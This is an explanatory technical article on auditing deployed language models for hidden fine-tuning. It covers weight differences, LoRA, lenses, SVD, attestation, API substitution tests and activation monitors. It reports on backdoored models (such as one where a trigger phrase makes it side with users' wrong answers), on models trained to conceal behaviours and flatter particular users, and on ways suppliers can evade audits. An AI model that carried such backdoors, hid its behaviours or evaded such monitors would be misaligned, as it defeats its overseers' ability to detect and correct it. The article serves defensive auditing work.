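# Detecting hidden task adaptation in deployed language models through interpretability audits

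## What a hidden adaptation is and what it changes inside a model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer trains it by adjusting billions of numbers until the predictions are good. Anyone with a copy of those numbers can train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. This is the ordinary way to fit a general model to a particular job, and usually nobody has a reason to conceal it. A hidden adaptation is fine-tuning towards a task or behaviour that the supplier does not disclose, or that does not show on ordinary prompts. An interpretability audit looks for such training in the model's numbers and the intermediate results it computes, as well as in its answers.

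Suppose a consumer advice service buys a general assistant from a supplier, who describes it as an unmodified copy of a well-known open model. In fact, the supplier has fine-tuned it on several thousand old insurance claims, each graded from A (pay at once) to E (dispute). The assistant still drafts letters and summarises documents much as the original did. But when a client asks whether a claim is worth pursuing, the answer follows the insurers' grades, and nobody at the service knows about the training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) lists several ways a model can reach its users through steps they cannot observe, including fine-tuning by third parties, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and open weights that anyone may alter.

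### The parts of a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers (nostalgebraist, 2020, *interpreting GPT*). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (48 in this version of GPT-2), and the model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

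Each layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's. In the sentence "The insurer rejected the claim because it was late", a head might carry information from "claim" to "it". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix (a rectangular table of numbers), applies a simple non-linear function that lets some of the results through and damps others, and uses a second matrix to turn what is left into a vector of the original length. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation of these steps, in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second determines what each detected pattern contributes to the output.

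Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its result to it:

vector after the layer = vector before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and information passes between layers only through it. At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the total into one score per vocabulary token. Because the total is a sum, each score is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step. Ferrando and colleagues split it into one contribution from every head, one from every MLP block and one from the original token. An auditor can therefore measure how much a given head raised the score of "E" relative to that of "A". However, the increase can also be spread evenly over a hundred heads, in which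 case none of them stands out.

A component is a part of the model that an auditor can examine or alter separately, such as a head, an MLP block or a single matrix. Dividing a model this way is more a convenience than a reflection of how its functions are separated. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single heads and single neurons (the individual values between the two matrices of an MLP block) respond to several unrelated things, so a head that helps to grade claims probably does other things too.

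The entries in the matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every user and prompt. The model's activations are the vectors it computes anew for each text as it produces an answer. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which changes the activations and sometimes the answer.

### What fine-tuning changes

In full fine-tuning, the trainer starts from the existing weights and adjusts all of them, in small steps, so that the wanted outputs become more probable. If W is a matrix in the suspect model (the one under audit) and W_ref is the same matrix in a reference model (usually the one that the suspect started from), the weight difference is

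ΔW = W − W_ref

and, given the right reference, it records everything that the training did to that matrix.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced a cheaper method in *LoRA*, which is short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product supplies the change:

W = W₀ + BA

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, and full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. With LoRA at rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so the trainer adjusts only 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many.

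The rank matters to an auditor because it limits what the change can do. A reduces the incoming vector to eight numbers, and B uses them to mix eight fixed directions (vectors considered without regard to length). Whatever the input text, the update can only add some mixture of those eight directions. Hu and colleagues found that for GPT-3, with vectors of 12,288 numbers, a rank of one or two could be enough. Full fine-tuning does not limit the rank in this way, but the auditor of a LoRA-trained model may have only a handful of directions per matrix to examine. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of factorising a matrix, recovers them from ΔW.

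However, the finished model may show no sign of LoRA. The supplier can add BA to W₀ once and ship the sum, which has the same shape as the original and runs at the same speed. Someone who opens the claims assistant's files then finds matrices of the ordinary size, and must subtract W₀ to see the change. The operator of a service can also subtract one BA and add another, which Hu and colleagues describe as a quick operation, so the weights behind a service may change from one week to the next.

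The claims assistant underwent narrow fine-tuning, meaning that all its new training data concern one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) summarises earlier research as showing that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has and leaves its weights very close to their original values. The original assistant could already discuss deductibles and police reports. An auditor should therefore expect a slight change to existing mechanisms and is unlikely to find anything like a separate claims module.

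### Reading a direction as tokens

A vector of several thousand numbers tells a human reader nothing. The simplest way to turn one into words is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced. (A logit is a token's score before its conversion to a probability.) The trick is to apply the model's last step too early. Take the residual-stream vector h from some middle layer, skip all the layers that remain, and send h straight to the output:

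logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax converts scores into probabilities, giving a ranked list of tokens. When nostalgebraist ran GPT-2 on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the middle layers after "model with 175" decoded to "million", but the model's final prediction was a comma. The true next word was "billion".

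In an audit, the input to the lens is often the suspect's activation minus the reference's on the same text, or a direction taken from ΔW. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, call the resulting list a token readout. They expect a good method to return readouts with "whale" at the top for a model trained to talk about whales. For the claims assistant, one would hope for "claim", "deductible" or "adjuster". Such a list identifies a subject but doesn't show whether the assistant grades claims generously or harshly.

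The logit lens assumes that a middle layer stores a concept along the same direction as the last layer does. There is some reason to expect this, since each layer only adds to the stream. But in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) could not get plausible predictions from the logit lens for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Their tuned lens trains a correction for each layer. A later variant, the J-lens, first multiplies h by a matrix J that records how a small change at that layer shifts the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the J-lens reduces to the logit lens if J is the identity matrix.

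### Specialisation without training

A supplier can build a claims grader without changing any of the model's weights. A system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before every conversation, can contain the grading rules. Retrieval can fetch similar claims from a database and add them to the prompt. Routing can send questions about claims to a different model and everything else to the advertised one. A system prompt or a retrieved document changes the activations because it changes the text the model processes. But an auditor who runs the suspect and reference models on the same text, without the supplier's additions, will find no difference in their weights or activations.

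From outside, these arrangements are hard to distinguish from training. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that a test that identifies a model from its text can wrongly indicate substitution merely because an honest provider uses a different system prompt. Routing can be just as difficult to detect, because an endpoint (the address at which a provider's service answers requests) may pass only a small share of requests to a substitute, a case that *API-TAIL* (2026) examines. The categories also overlap, since *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) counts a fine-tuned variant of the promised model among the possible substitutes. If the supplier in the example routed claims to a fine-tuned copy and gave the auditor only the original, the audit of the weights would find nothing even though the adaptation was real. An auditor must therefore establish which weights are used to answer users before comparing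 anything.

### Triggers, and why testing can miss them

An adaptation is undisclosed if the supplier does not mention it, and triggered if a particular word, topic or situation in the prompt activates it. The claims assistant's adaptation is undisclosed but not triggered, so anybody who asks it to assess a few claims can see the result. If the supplier had instead trained it to answer "E" only when the file names one particular repair firm, nearly every claim would get the original model's answer. A triggered adaptation can also be disclosed, for example if the manual documents a keyword that produces a special output format.

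Researchers call a secret trigger together with its behaviour a backdoor. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the trigger may be a rare string, a topic, or a reference to events after the end of the model's training data, and an evaluator who does not know it never sees the behaviour. Khilar (2026) gives a small example in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. A model answers questions about capital cities and has been trained to ignore wrong suggestions from the user. When the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. The phrase is four tokens long and the vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so a tester trying four-token phrases blindly would have about six billion billion to try.

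Broader triggers are easier to hit, but the tester still has to recognise the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to show harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to military matters, and took care to keep the quirks out of other conversations. On prompts without the trigger, the models showed their quirk in 0.14% of answers on average. A tester who read a thousand such answers would see the quirk once or twice, and would need some reason to find it suspicious.

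Conversation is still a useful test for some hidden behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an investigator agent (a language model that runs an audit with a given set of tools) on models with hidden behaviours. Using only chat, the agent reliably found behaviours that appear in ordinary responses, such as flattery and self-promotion. The case for looking inside the model is strongest when the behaviour is rare and nobody can guess what triggers it.

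### What an audit can ask

An audit may show whether a model was changed, what it was trained to do, and which components produce the new behavior. For the claims assistant, the auditor can establish whether the model was changed by subtracting the reference weights from the deployed weights. If the supplier promised an unmodified model and the difference ΔW from the correct reference is not zero, the promise was false, whatever the training was for. To find out that the training concerned insurance claims, the auditor has to interpret the change, for instance with a token readout. To show that certain heads or matrices produce the grades, the auditor has to alter them and check whether the grading changes.

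Answering one of these questions may leave the others open. Khilar recovered a token of the trigger phrase by examining a set of early weight matrices, then restored all of those weights to their original values. The backdoor still worked on 97% of prompts that contained the trigger. The behaviour therefore did not depend on these matrices, even though they had contained a readable trace of the trigger.

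Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between taking a network apart to learn what each component does and starting with a concept to find the components that correspond to it. An auditor who suspects claims grading can look for where the model represents a grade, while one with no suspicion must start with whatever has changed in the model and work out what it is for.

### Why researchers plant behaviours

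Scoring an audit requires knowing the right answer, which outsiders rarely know for a commercial model. Researchers therefore train a known behaviour into a model and test whether an auditor who has not been told about it can identify it. Researchers call such a model a model organism. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 model organisms, covering 14 different behaviours, from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta.

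They planted the behaviours in two ways. In transcript training, the model learns from conversations in which an assistant displays the behaviour. They used 6,000 conversations for each behaviour, half of them demonstrations and half ordinary chat. In document training, the model learns from synthetic texts that describe the behaviour. They generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a made-up assistant had behaved in the intended way, and the model took on the behaviour when told it was that assistant. To produce the claims assistant, transcript training would use examples of graded claims, and document training would use reports about an assistant that grades claims.

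How a model acquired a behaviour affects how easily an auditor can detect it in the model's internals. Szablewski and colleagues trained the same quirks into models by seven methods, matched the quirks' strength as closely as they could, and still found large differences in what interpretability tools could recover. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may not represent models with broader training well. The supplier in the example was building a working claims grader rather than a test case, so a tool that succeeds on planted behaviours might do better or worse on the claims assistant.

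## Settling access, identity and the reference model

Before starting, the claims assistant's auditor needs to know what the supplier will let them examine, whether the copy they examine is the one that answers clients, and which model to compare it with. A mistake on any of these can invalidate the rest of the audit. For example, an auditor who subtracts the wrong reference model may find a large difference that has nothing to do with insurance.

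### Levels of access

With black-box access, an auditor can send prompts and read the answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also use the weights and activations without restriction and fine-tune the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes many intermediate levels, such as a service that returns token probabilities with its text. It also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as training data, source code and internal test results.

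| Access | Methods it permits | Was the model changed? | What was it trained to do? | Which components carry it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text outputs | Conversation; statistical comparison with the claimed model's answers | Sometimes, though a new system prompt can look the same | Only if a prompt sets off the behaviour | No |
| Token probabilities | The same, plus tracking of small shifts in probability | More often, with the same ambiguity | Only if a prompt sets off the behaviour | No |
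| Activations | Activation differences, token readouts | Yes, given a reference run on the same text | Often suggests a subject | Candidates only, unless the auditor can also alter activations |
| Weights | All of the above, plus weight differences, removing or restoring components, further fine-tuning | Yes, given the right reference | Often suggests a subject, which the auditor can then test | Yes, by altering them |
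| Training data and records | Reading the data, earlier versions and internal tests | Yes, if the records are complete | Yes, if the records are complete | No |

Training data can't replace access to the model. If the supplier withholds only the graded claims, the records will still look complete, and auditors will be able to detect the omission only by examining the weights.

### The argument over access

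Casper and colleagues argue that a black-box tester has to guess which inputs matter, and that such guesses have proved unreliable for finding backdoors. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. In their example, an auditor fears that a model flatters users by tailoring its answers to their politics. Chatting with the model can only produce examples in which it apparently does not. The auditor would have stronger evidence against tailoring if a classifier working on the model's internal vectors could not tell whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. This would still not be proof, because the classifier might be too weak, and Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect.

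*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, arguing that querying a system shows how it would behave in practice and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. Querying is useful because the weights given to an auditor may not be the ones in use, but it helps little with a rare behaviour whose trigger nobody can guess.

Developers limit access because a leak could expose trade secrets or let others misuse the model. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can run code on the developer's servers without the weights leaving them, or work on site, as nuclear inspectors do, under confidentiality terms like those for financial auditors. With remote access, some quantities an auditor might request, such as products of weights and activations, could allow someone to reconstruct the weights. Remote access would let the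 claims auditor compute ΔW, but the auditor would depend on the supplier to load the right file.

### Proving that the inspected model is the deployed one

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing any number in the file changes the string. If the hash of the supplier's file matches the one the original developer published, the two files are identical. A mismatch does not prove that the model was adapted, because storing the same weights at lower numerical precision also changes the hash. Hashing a stored file also does not show which file the server loads.

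Hardware attestation, described in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), addresses this gap. It uses a trusted execution environment, a region of a processor that even the machine's operating system cannot read. The hardware keeps a running hash of the code and data loaded into the region and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, so a remote party can check the signature. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the audit inside this region, including hashes of the model's weights and code in the attestation, and giving users attestations that they are reaching the audited model.

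The slowdown looks tolerable. When *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with and without this protection, throughput under 64 simultaneous requests fell by less than 3%, although the first token took 16% longer to arrive. It is harder to ensure that the attestation covers the model itself. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that users must now trust the hardware vendor, and that the operator must configure the hardware to measure the model file, which not all deployments do. A valid attestation may therefore cover the boot software but not identify the weights.

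Another approach is to replay the supplier's answers. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the fact that a model's choice of token depends on its scores and on random noise, which a seed number fixes. A verifier with the claimed weights and the same seed can recompute each choice and measure the gap

δ = max over tokens i of (ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (ℓ* + T·g*)

where ℓ is a token's score, g its random noise, T the temperature (the setting that controls randomness), and the asterisk marks the token that the provider returned. The gap is zero when provider and verifier agree. Rounding differs between machines, so agreement is not perfect, but over 98% of tokens matched.

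The method detected within 300 tokens that weights had been compressed to 4 bits, with an AUC above 0.999. AUC is the probability that a test scores a random cheating case above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance. For open models, an auditor can set the temperature to zero, which removes the noise and the need for a shared seed. But to catch the claims grader, the auditor would have to replay conversations about claims, since other answers might match the original model's. Mathematical proofs of correct computation would give stronger guarantees, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

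### Testing a service from outside

If the supplier won't cooperate, the auditor can run the claimed model independently and test whether the service's answers follow the same distribution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that one such test did no better than chance when a compressed substitute generated 20% of the answers. Classifiers trained to tell compressed models' text from the originals' were right about half the time.

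These tests can also reject honest providers. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the open model Qwen3.5-27B as a coding agent in nine legitimate configurations, which varied settings such as the system prompt and whether the model reasons before answering. Each of the six published tests they tried rejected the honest service in at least one configuration. Three of the configurations shifted the agent's behaviour further from the default than three real derivatives of the model did, with median distances of 4.6 to 13.5 against 1.7 to 3.1 in standardised units. No single tolerance can therefore accept those configurations and still exclude the derivatives. Using four batches of tasks instead of one raised the average rate of false accusations from 23.7% to 37.0%, because a larger sample makes harmless differences easier to detect.

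Their remedy is to list the authorised configurations in advance and collect reference behaviour in each. For every configuration g, the test computes a p-value p_g, which is small if the evidence fits g badly. It rejects the supplier's claim only if

max over g of p_g ≤ 0.05

so that a single configuration that explains all the evidence is enough to clear the provider. Across 18 settings, the method caught 97% of substitutes on average at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It separated further-trained derivatives perfectly (AUC 1.000) and did worst on models made by averaging the claimed weights with a relative's (0.877). However, the main evidence came from coding tasks, and an adaptation confined to insurance claims might leave little trace there.

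Providers can also mix models. *API-TAIL* looks for individual answers that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write. It scores each answer by

z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

under the claimed model, then picks the one temperature that centres the scores of the whole batch. This absorbs most honest differences in settings. The test then counts the answers that still score above 3. With 200 requests, a tenth of them answered by a substitute, it raised the alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request format, and at most 6.9% of the time on any of 26 ordinary honest endpoints.

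The company that developed the test also reports a case where it clearly failed. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the model developer's own platform and giving long answers, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even at a substitution rate of 25%. A narrowly fine-tuned copy could easily be closer to the claimed model on ordinary questions than the previous release is.

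Token probabilities reveal smaller changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the prompt "x", ask for one token, and compare average log probabilities between two periods. This comparison can detect a single step of full fine-tuning. In more than four months of monitoring 189 endpoints, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. The two providers that answered their enquiries declined to give details. But only 23% of the endpoints available to them through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

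For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proposes searching for prompts on which the two most likely next tokens are almost tied. At a temperature near zero, a slight change in the weights can change which token the model outputs, and the auditor can see this in the text. Both methods detect change since a first measurement, whatever its cause, so neither can show that the service began with the right model. They are most useful if the auditor establishes the model's identity first and starts monitoring the same day.

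A supplier can defeat many of these tests by recognising the audit's prompts and sending them to the genuine model, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* points out. The auditor should therefore send prompts that resemble clients' questions, preferably through the advice service's own account.

### Adapters loaded at serving time

A supplier who used LoRA doesn't have to merge the update BA into the weights. The server can hold the unmodified base model and apply BA only to requests from a particular customer. Then the base file's hash matches the published one and its ΔW is zero, yet that customer receives the adapted model's answers. The auditor must ask for every adapter file and for the rule that decides when the server applies it, and an attestation must cover these too.

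Tests without access to the weights may help little. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found LoRA changes hard to detect with every method they tried. In a small Qwen model, 256 steps of full fine-tuning moved the weights about 250 times as far as 256 steps of LoRA. They used the same very low learning rate for both, so an adapter trained hard enough to grade claims could well move the weights further. Comparison is easy once the auditor has the adapter file, because the product of its two matrices, BA, is the weight difference from the base it was trained on.

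### What each reference isolates

Most assistants begin as a base model that has only learned to predict text. Ordinary post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Let P be the change this makes to a weight matrix, and H the change that later hidden training makes. The suspect model's matrix is then W_base + P + H, so the difference an auditor finds depends on which reference model's matrix they subtract.

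| Reference | Its weights | Suspect minus reference |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ancestor | W_base + P | H |
| Base model | W_base | P + H |
| Sibling with other post-training, P′ | W_base + P′ | P − P′ + H |
| Control model | W_base + P + C | H − C |

The direct ancestor is the best reference for establishing that hidden training took place, because only hidden training separates it from the suspect. If the reference is the base model or a sibling, the difference also includes the effect of ordinary post-training (P), which may be far larger than that of hidden training (H). Comparing the suspect with several siblings doesn't solve this, because the suspect's own P appears in every comparison.

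The control model allows a narrower comparison. It is trained from the same ancestor on the same prompts, but without the hidden behaviour, and this training produces the change C. For the claims assistant, a control might learn to write neutral replies to the same claims. Both models would learn the vocabulary of deductibles and police reports, so much of that change should cancel, leaving the grading and some random variation between training runs. An auditor needs the training prompts to build a control, so controls appear mainly in research, where they have exposed false alarms.

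This arithmetic is exact for weights but only a rough approximation for activations, because the layers are non-linear and the effects of P and H can interact.

The reference model also needs checking. If the "ancestor" the supplier provides is a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that has already learned to grade claims, H is in both models and does not show up in the difference between them. A file whose hash matches one the original developer published is safer than one that comes only from the supplier.

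### When the ancestor is unpublished

The auditor can ask for the ancestor under the same safeguards as the suspect model. Casper and colleagues list old versions of the weights among the records that help an audit. If the supplier refuses, the auditor can look for a published relative. Matching dimensions are poor evidence that two models are related, because independently trained models can share an architecture. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) uses seven such models with the same architecture as Llama-2-7B as negative cases for its lineage test.

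*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models began from separate random starting weights. The order of the units inside an MLP block is arbitrary, so a copy with the units shuffled was just as likely to arise. Unrelated models should therefore resemble each other no more than their shuffled copies do. When the models are related, the original order matches unusually well, and the test can detect this even after long fine-tuning. A second version of the test, which matches activations, can identify the shared parts of two models with different architectures. For example, it traced how Meta cut down Llama 3.1 8B to initialise Llama 3.2 3B. This version also withstands attempts to disguise the relationship, but unlike the first, it does not give exact p-values.

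A positive result shows that two models share an origin, but the candidate may be a sibling of the suspect rather than its parent. The auditor can try several relatives and use the closest as a provisional reference, though the difference between it and the suspect may include ordinary post-training. A negative result does not rule out influence, because a distilled model inherits none of the original's weights. *Training Leaves Traces* counts such a model as a non-descendant. For a distilled model, subtracting one set of weights from the other would be meaningless, so the auditor would have to compare the models' behaviour or examine the suspect on its own.

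## Comparing the weights

The auditor subtracts the weights of the claims assistant's direct ancestor from the assistant's own, which gives one ΔW for every matrix in the model. A model with 32 layers and seven matrices per layer, a common layout, has 224 of them, each with millions of entries. The auditor needs to reduce these to something a person can examine.

### How large the difference is

The simplest summary of a ΔW is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Comparing norms across matrices shows which ones the training changed. If the norm is zero for all but two kinds of attention matrix, the supplier probably trained an adapter on only those, since full fine-tuning would have changed the others too.

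However, the norm is weak evidence of what the training was for. All fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and a higher learning rate or a longer run tends to change them more, whatever the data. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the norm as a detector of harmful supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. Across four tests, its average AUC was between 0.64 and 0.74, which is better than chance but much too weak to support an accusation.

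The norm can even be large when the model's behaviour has not changed. A supplier can reorder the units inside an MLP block, and reorder the matrices on either side to match, without changing any of the model's answers. Subtraction then pairs each unit with the wrong one, and Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that this makes ΔW large in every direction. An auditor who finds implausibly large differences in the MLP blocks should try to realign the units before interpreting those differences.

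### Splitting the difference into directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, with the largest first:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each piece, v is an input pattern, u is the direction that the matrix writes when the pattern is present, and the singular value σ is the gain. This is easiest to see by multiplying ΔW by an incoming vector m:

ΔW m = σ₁(v₁·m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·m)u₂ + …

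The product v₁·m measures how strongly the input matches the first pattern. Suppose ΔW has only two non-zero singular values, 3 and 1, and an input matches both patterns with strength 2. The fine-tuned matrix then adds 6u₁ + 2u₂ to the original matrix's output.

The squared norm of ΔW equals the sum of the squared singular values, which is 3² + 1² = 10 in this example. The first piece accounts for 90% of this, so an auditor could discard the second and keep most of the change. If ΔW instead had ten singular values of 1, its norm would be the same, but each piece would account for only 10%. The stable rank is the squared norm divided by the largest squared singular value, and it gives a rough count of the directions that matter. It is about 1.1 in the first case and 10 in the second.

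For the claims assistant, nothing guarantees that v₁ matches questions about claims and u₁ pushes the answer towards a low grade, as one would hope. SVD sorts directions by size and forces them to be at right angles to each other, but training doesn't necessarily store one behaviour in each. If the supplier also taught the assistant a new style of letter, using far more data, the leading directions might mostly reflect the letters. Petrowitsch and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own experiments, in which the hidden behaviours made up between 20% and 50% of the training examples. They did not test small shares.

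### Matrices that write and matrices that read

Each attention or MLP block ends with a matrix that produces the vector the block adds to the residual stream. Petrowitsch and colleagues call these matrices writers. The block's other matrices, which they call readers, take the residual stream as input. Readers include the query, key and value matrices, which determine which positions an attention head attends to and what it copies from them, and the first matrix of the MLP block.

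| Matrix | Input pattern v | Output direction u |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | A pattern over the block's internal values, with no direct token readout | A direction in the residual stream, which a lens can decode into tokens |
| Reader | A direction in the residual stream, which shows what the block now responds to | A pattern over the block's internal values, with no direct token readout |

A lens can decode only vectors that belong to the residual stream, such as a writer's u. A reader's u lists changes to the block's internal values, so multiplying it by the unembedding matrix would produce meaningless scores even if the dimensions matched. The reader's v belongs to the residual stream, but it describes the input that triggers the change, not what the model does next.

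Methods that examine only the writers therefore cannot detect when a supplier has changed the model's behaviour by training only the readers, because the writers' weight differences will all be zero.

### Using the directions to monitor a model

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use directions from the matrices that write to the residual stream to find inputs that trigger behaviour learned in fine-tuning. In every layer, they subtract the base model's attention-output and final MLP matrices from the fine-tuned model's. They keep the 20 directions u with the largest singular values from each difference, which gives 40 per layer.

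They then calibrate the monitor on ordinary traffic from two collections of chatbot conversations. For every token, they compute the cosine similarity between the model's activation and each direction. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The monitor stores the lowest and highest values for each direction. If a later input produces a value outside that range, the monitor flags the input and widens the range to include it. A repeat of the same attack may then go unflagged, so somebody needs to investigate the first flag.

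The false-alarm rate falls as traffic accumulates. Among n ordinary inputs in random order, the latest has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound drops below 1% only after about 256,000 inputs. The actual rate may fall below 1% much sooner, because one unusual text can set new maximums or minimums in many directions at once.

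Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models trained to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. Their nine set-ups included LoRA, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from poisoned human feedback. They report that the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions, with false-alarm rates below 1%. But in their detailed results for one LoRA model, it flagged only 27% of prompts before the model began to answer, and 67% by the end of the answer. That model's trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan think the calibration traffic had widened the monitor's normal range to include these words, and the monitor did much better in a rerun with different ones.

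Another test used models that developers had trained to forget a subject, and counted questions about that subject as the anomaly. The monitor flagged 91% of completions about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of harmful requests in another, but only 36% of questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity in a third. The false alarm rate on the calibration traffic stayed below 2%.

These figures measure how well the monitor catches suspicious inputs. For an audit before deployment, Zhong and Raghunathan instead looked at which texts scored highest and lowest along each direction. They ran a million conversations through three released instruction-tuned models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, another language model summarised the top ten and bottom ten conversations in at most ten words.

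A keyword search of these summaries found several differences between the models. Emoji appeared in the summaries of 26 of Qwen's directions, two of Llama's and one of OLMo's. To check this difference, each model answered 50 prompts for which emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used them in half its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models also had directions concerning prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. OLMo's training data is public, and about one in a thousand examples in a sample of it concerned Midjourney.

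The directions did not closely match the training data, however. Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of the OLMo examples that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled, yet none of OLMo's summaries mentioned politics. They suggest that data can be present without changing behaviour much. An auditor who finds no direction for a subject therefore has only weak evidence that the supplier never trained on it. The method also depends on the conversations that the auditor supplies. If none of them contains an insurance claim, even a direction that responds strongly to claims will get a misleading summary.

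Since the method needs a reference model, they also tried SVD on the fine-tuned weights alone. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others, so this is at best a fallback for an auditor who can't find the reference model.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

If a few directions account for most of the change, the auditor can build a model that includes only those directions. SVD rank truncation replaces each ΔW with its first piece, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and adds it to the reference weights. The auditor then talks to the resulting model.

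The idea came from the AuditBench models. Their developers planted a behaviour in each model, then trained the model not to admit to it. In one of these models, most of the weight differences had stable ranks between 1 and 2. This suggested that the strongest direction might hold the planted behaviour and the weaker ones the effects of the later training. If so, truncation would remove the secrecy and leave the behaviour.

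The first published test gave each truncated model 15 prompts asking it to describe its unusual traits. An investigator agent read the answers and proposed ten possible behaviours, and the audit succeeded if one was right. Success rates were 85–98% for document-trained models but only 18–38% for transcript-trained ones. One document-trained model had learned to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. With its full weights, it gave a bland answer about hedging too much, but after truncation it said that it might be too agreeable with users who claimed certain professional affiliations.

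A later workshop paper, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, confirms the pattern. It reports substantial improvements over earlier methods on document-trained models and results near the baseline on transcript-trained ones. It also introduces a method that needs only the models' output scores and performs equally well, so this kind of success may not require access to the weights.

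The gap between the two kinds of training may exist because documents put the behaviour into words, so a model that learns from them can also describe it. Before the training against confession, document-trained models admitted to their behaviour 59% of the time and transcript-trained models 10.5% of the time. Even removing the secrecy perfectly would not make a model describe something it had never learned to put into words. A claims grader trained on old claims and their grades probably resembles the transcript-trained models, so its auditor should test how the truncated model grades claims, as well as asking it to confess.

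The workshop paper concludes that the changes from fine-tuning are "geometrically concentrated", but this may partly reflect the test models, each of which had one planted behaviour and a LoRA adapter. The method was less successful on a model that had learned to exploit 52 biases in a reward model (the model that scores answers during training). The agent found none of the biases with one direction kept per matrix and three with two directions. With three directions, it still found only three biases but did work out that reward models were involved. The idea that the first direction holds the behaviour and the others hold the secrecy also remains unverified. An adaptation spread over many directions would be even harder to detect.

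### Turning directions into words

The auditor can also interpret a direction without running the suspect model. Petrowitsch and colleagues apply the logit lens to a writer's u by rescaling it to the length of a typical activation and decoding it like one. SVD does not determine the sign of a direction, because reversing the signs of both u and v leaves their product unchanged, so the auditor has to decode both u and −u. One of the two resulting token lists may reflect the behaviour, while the other reflects its opposite or noise.

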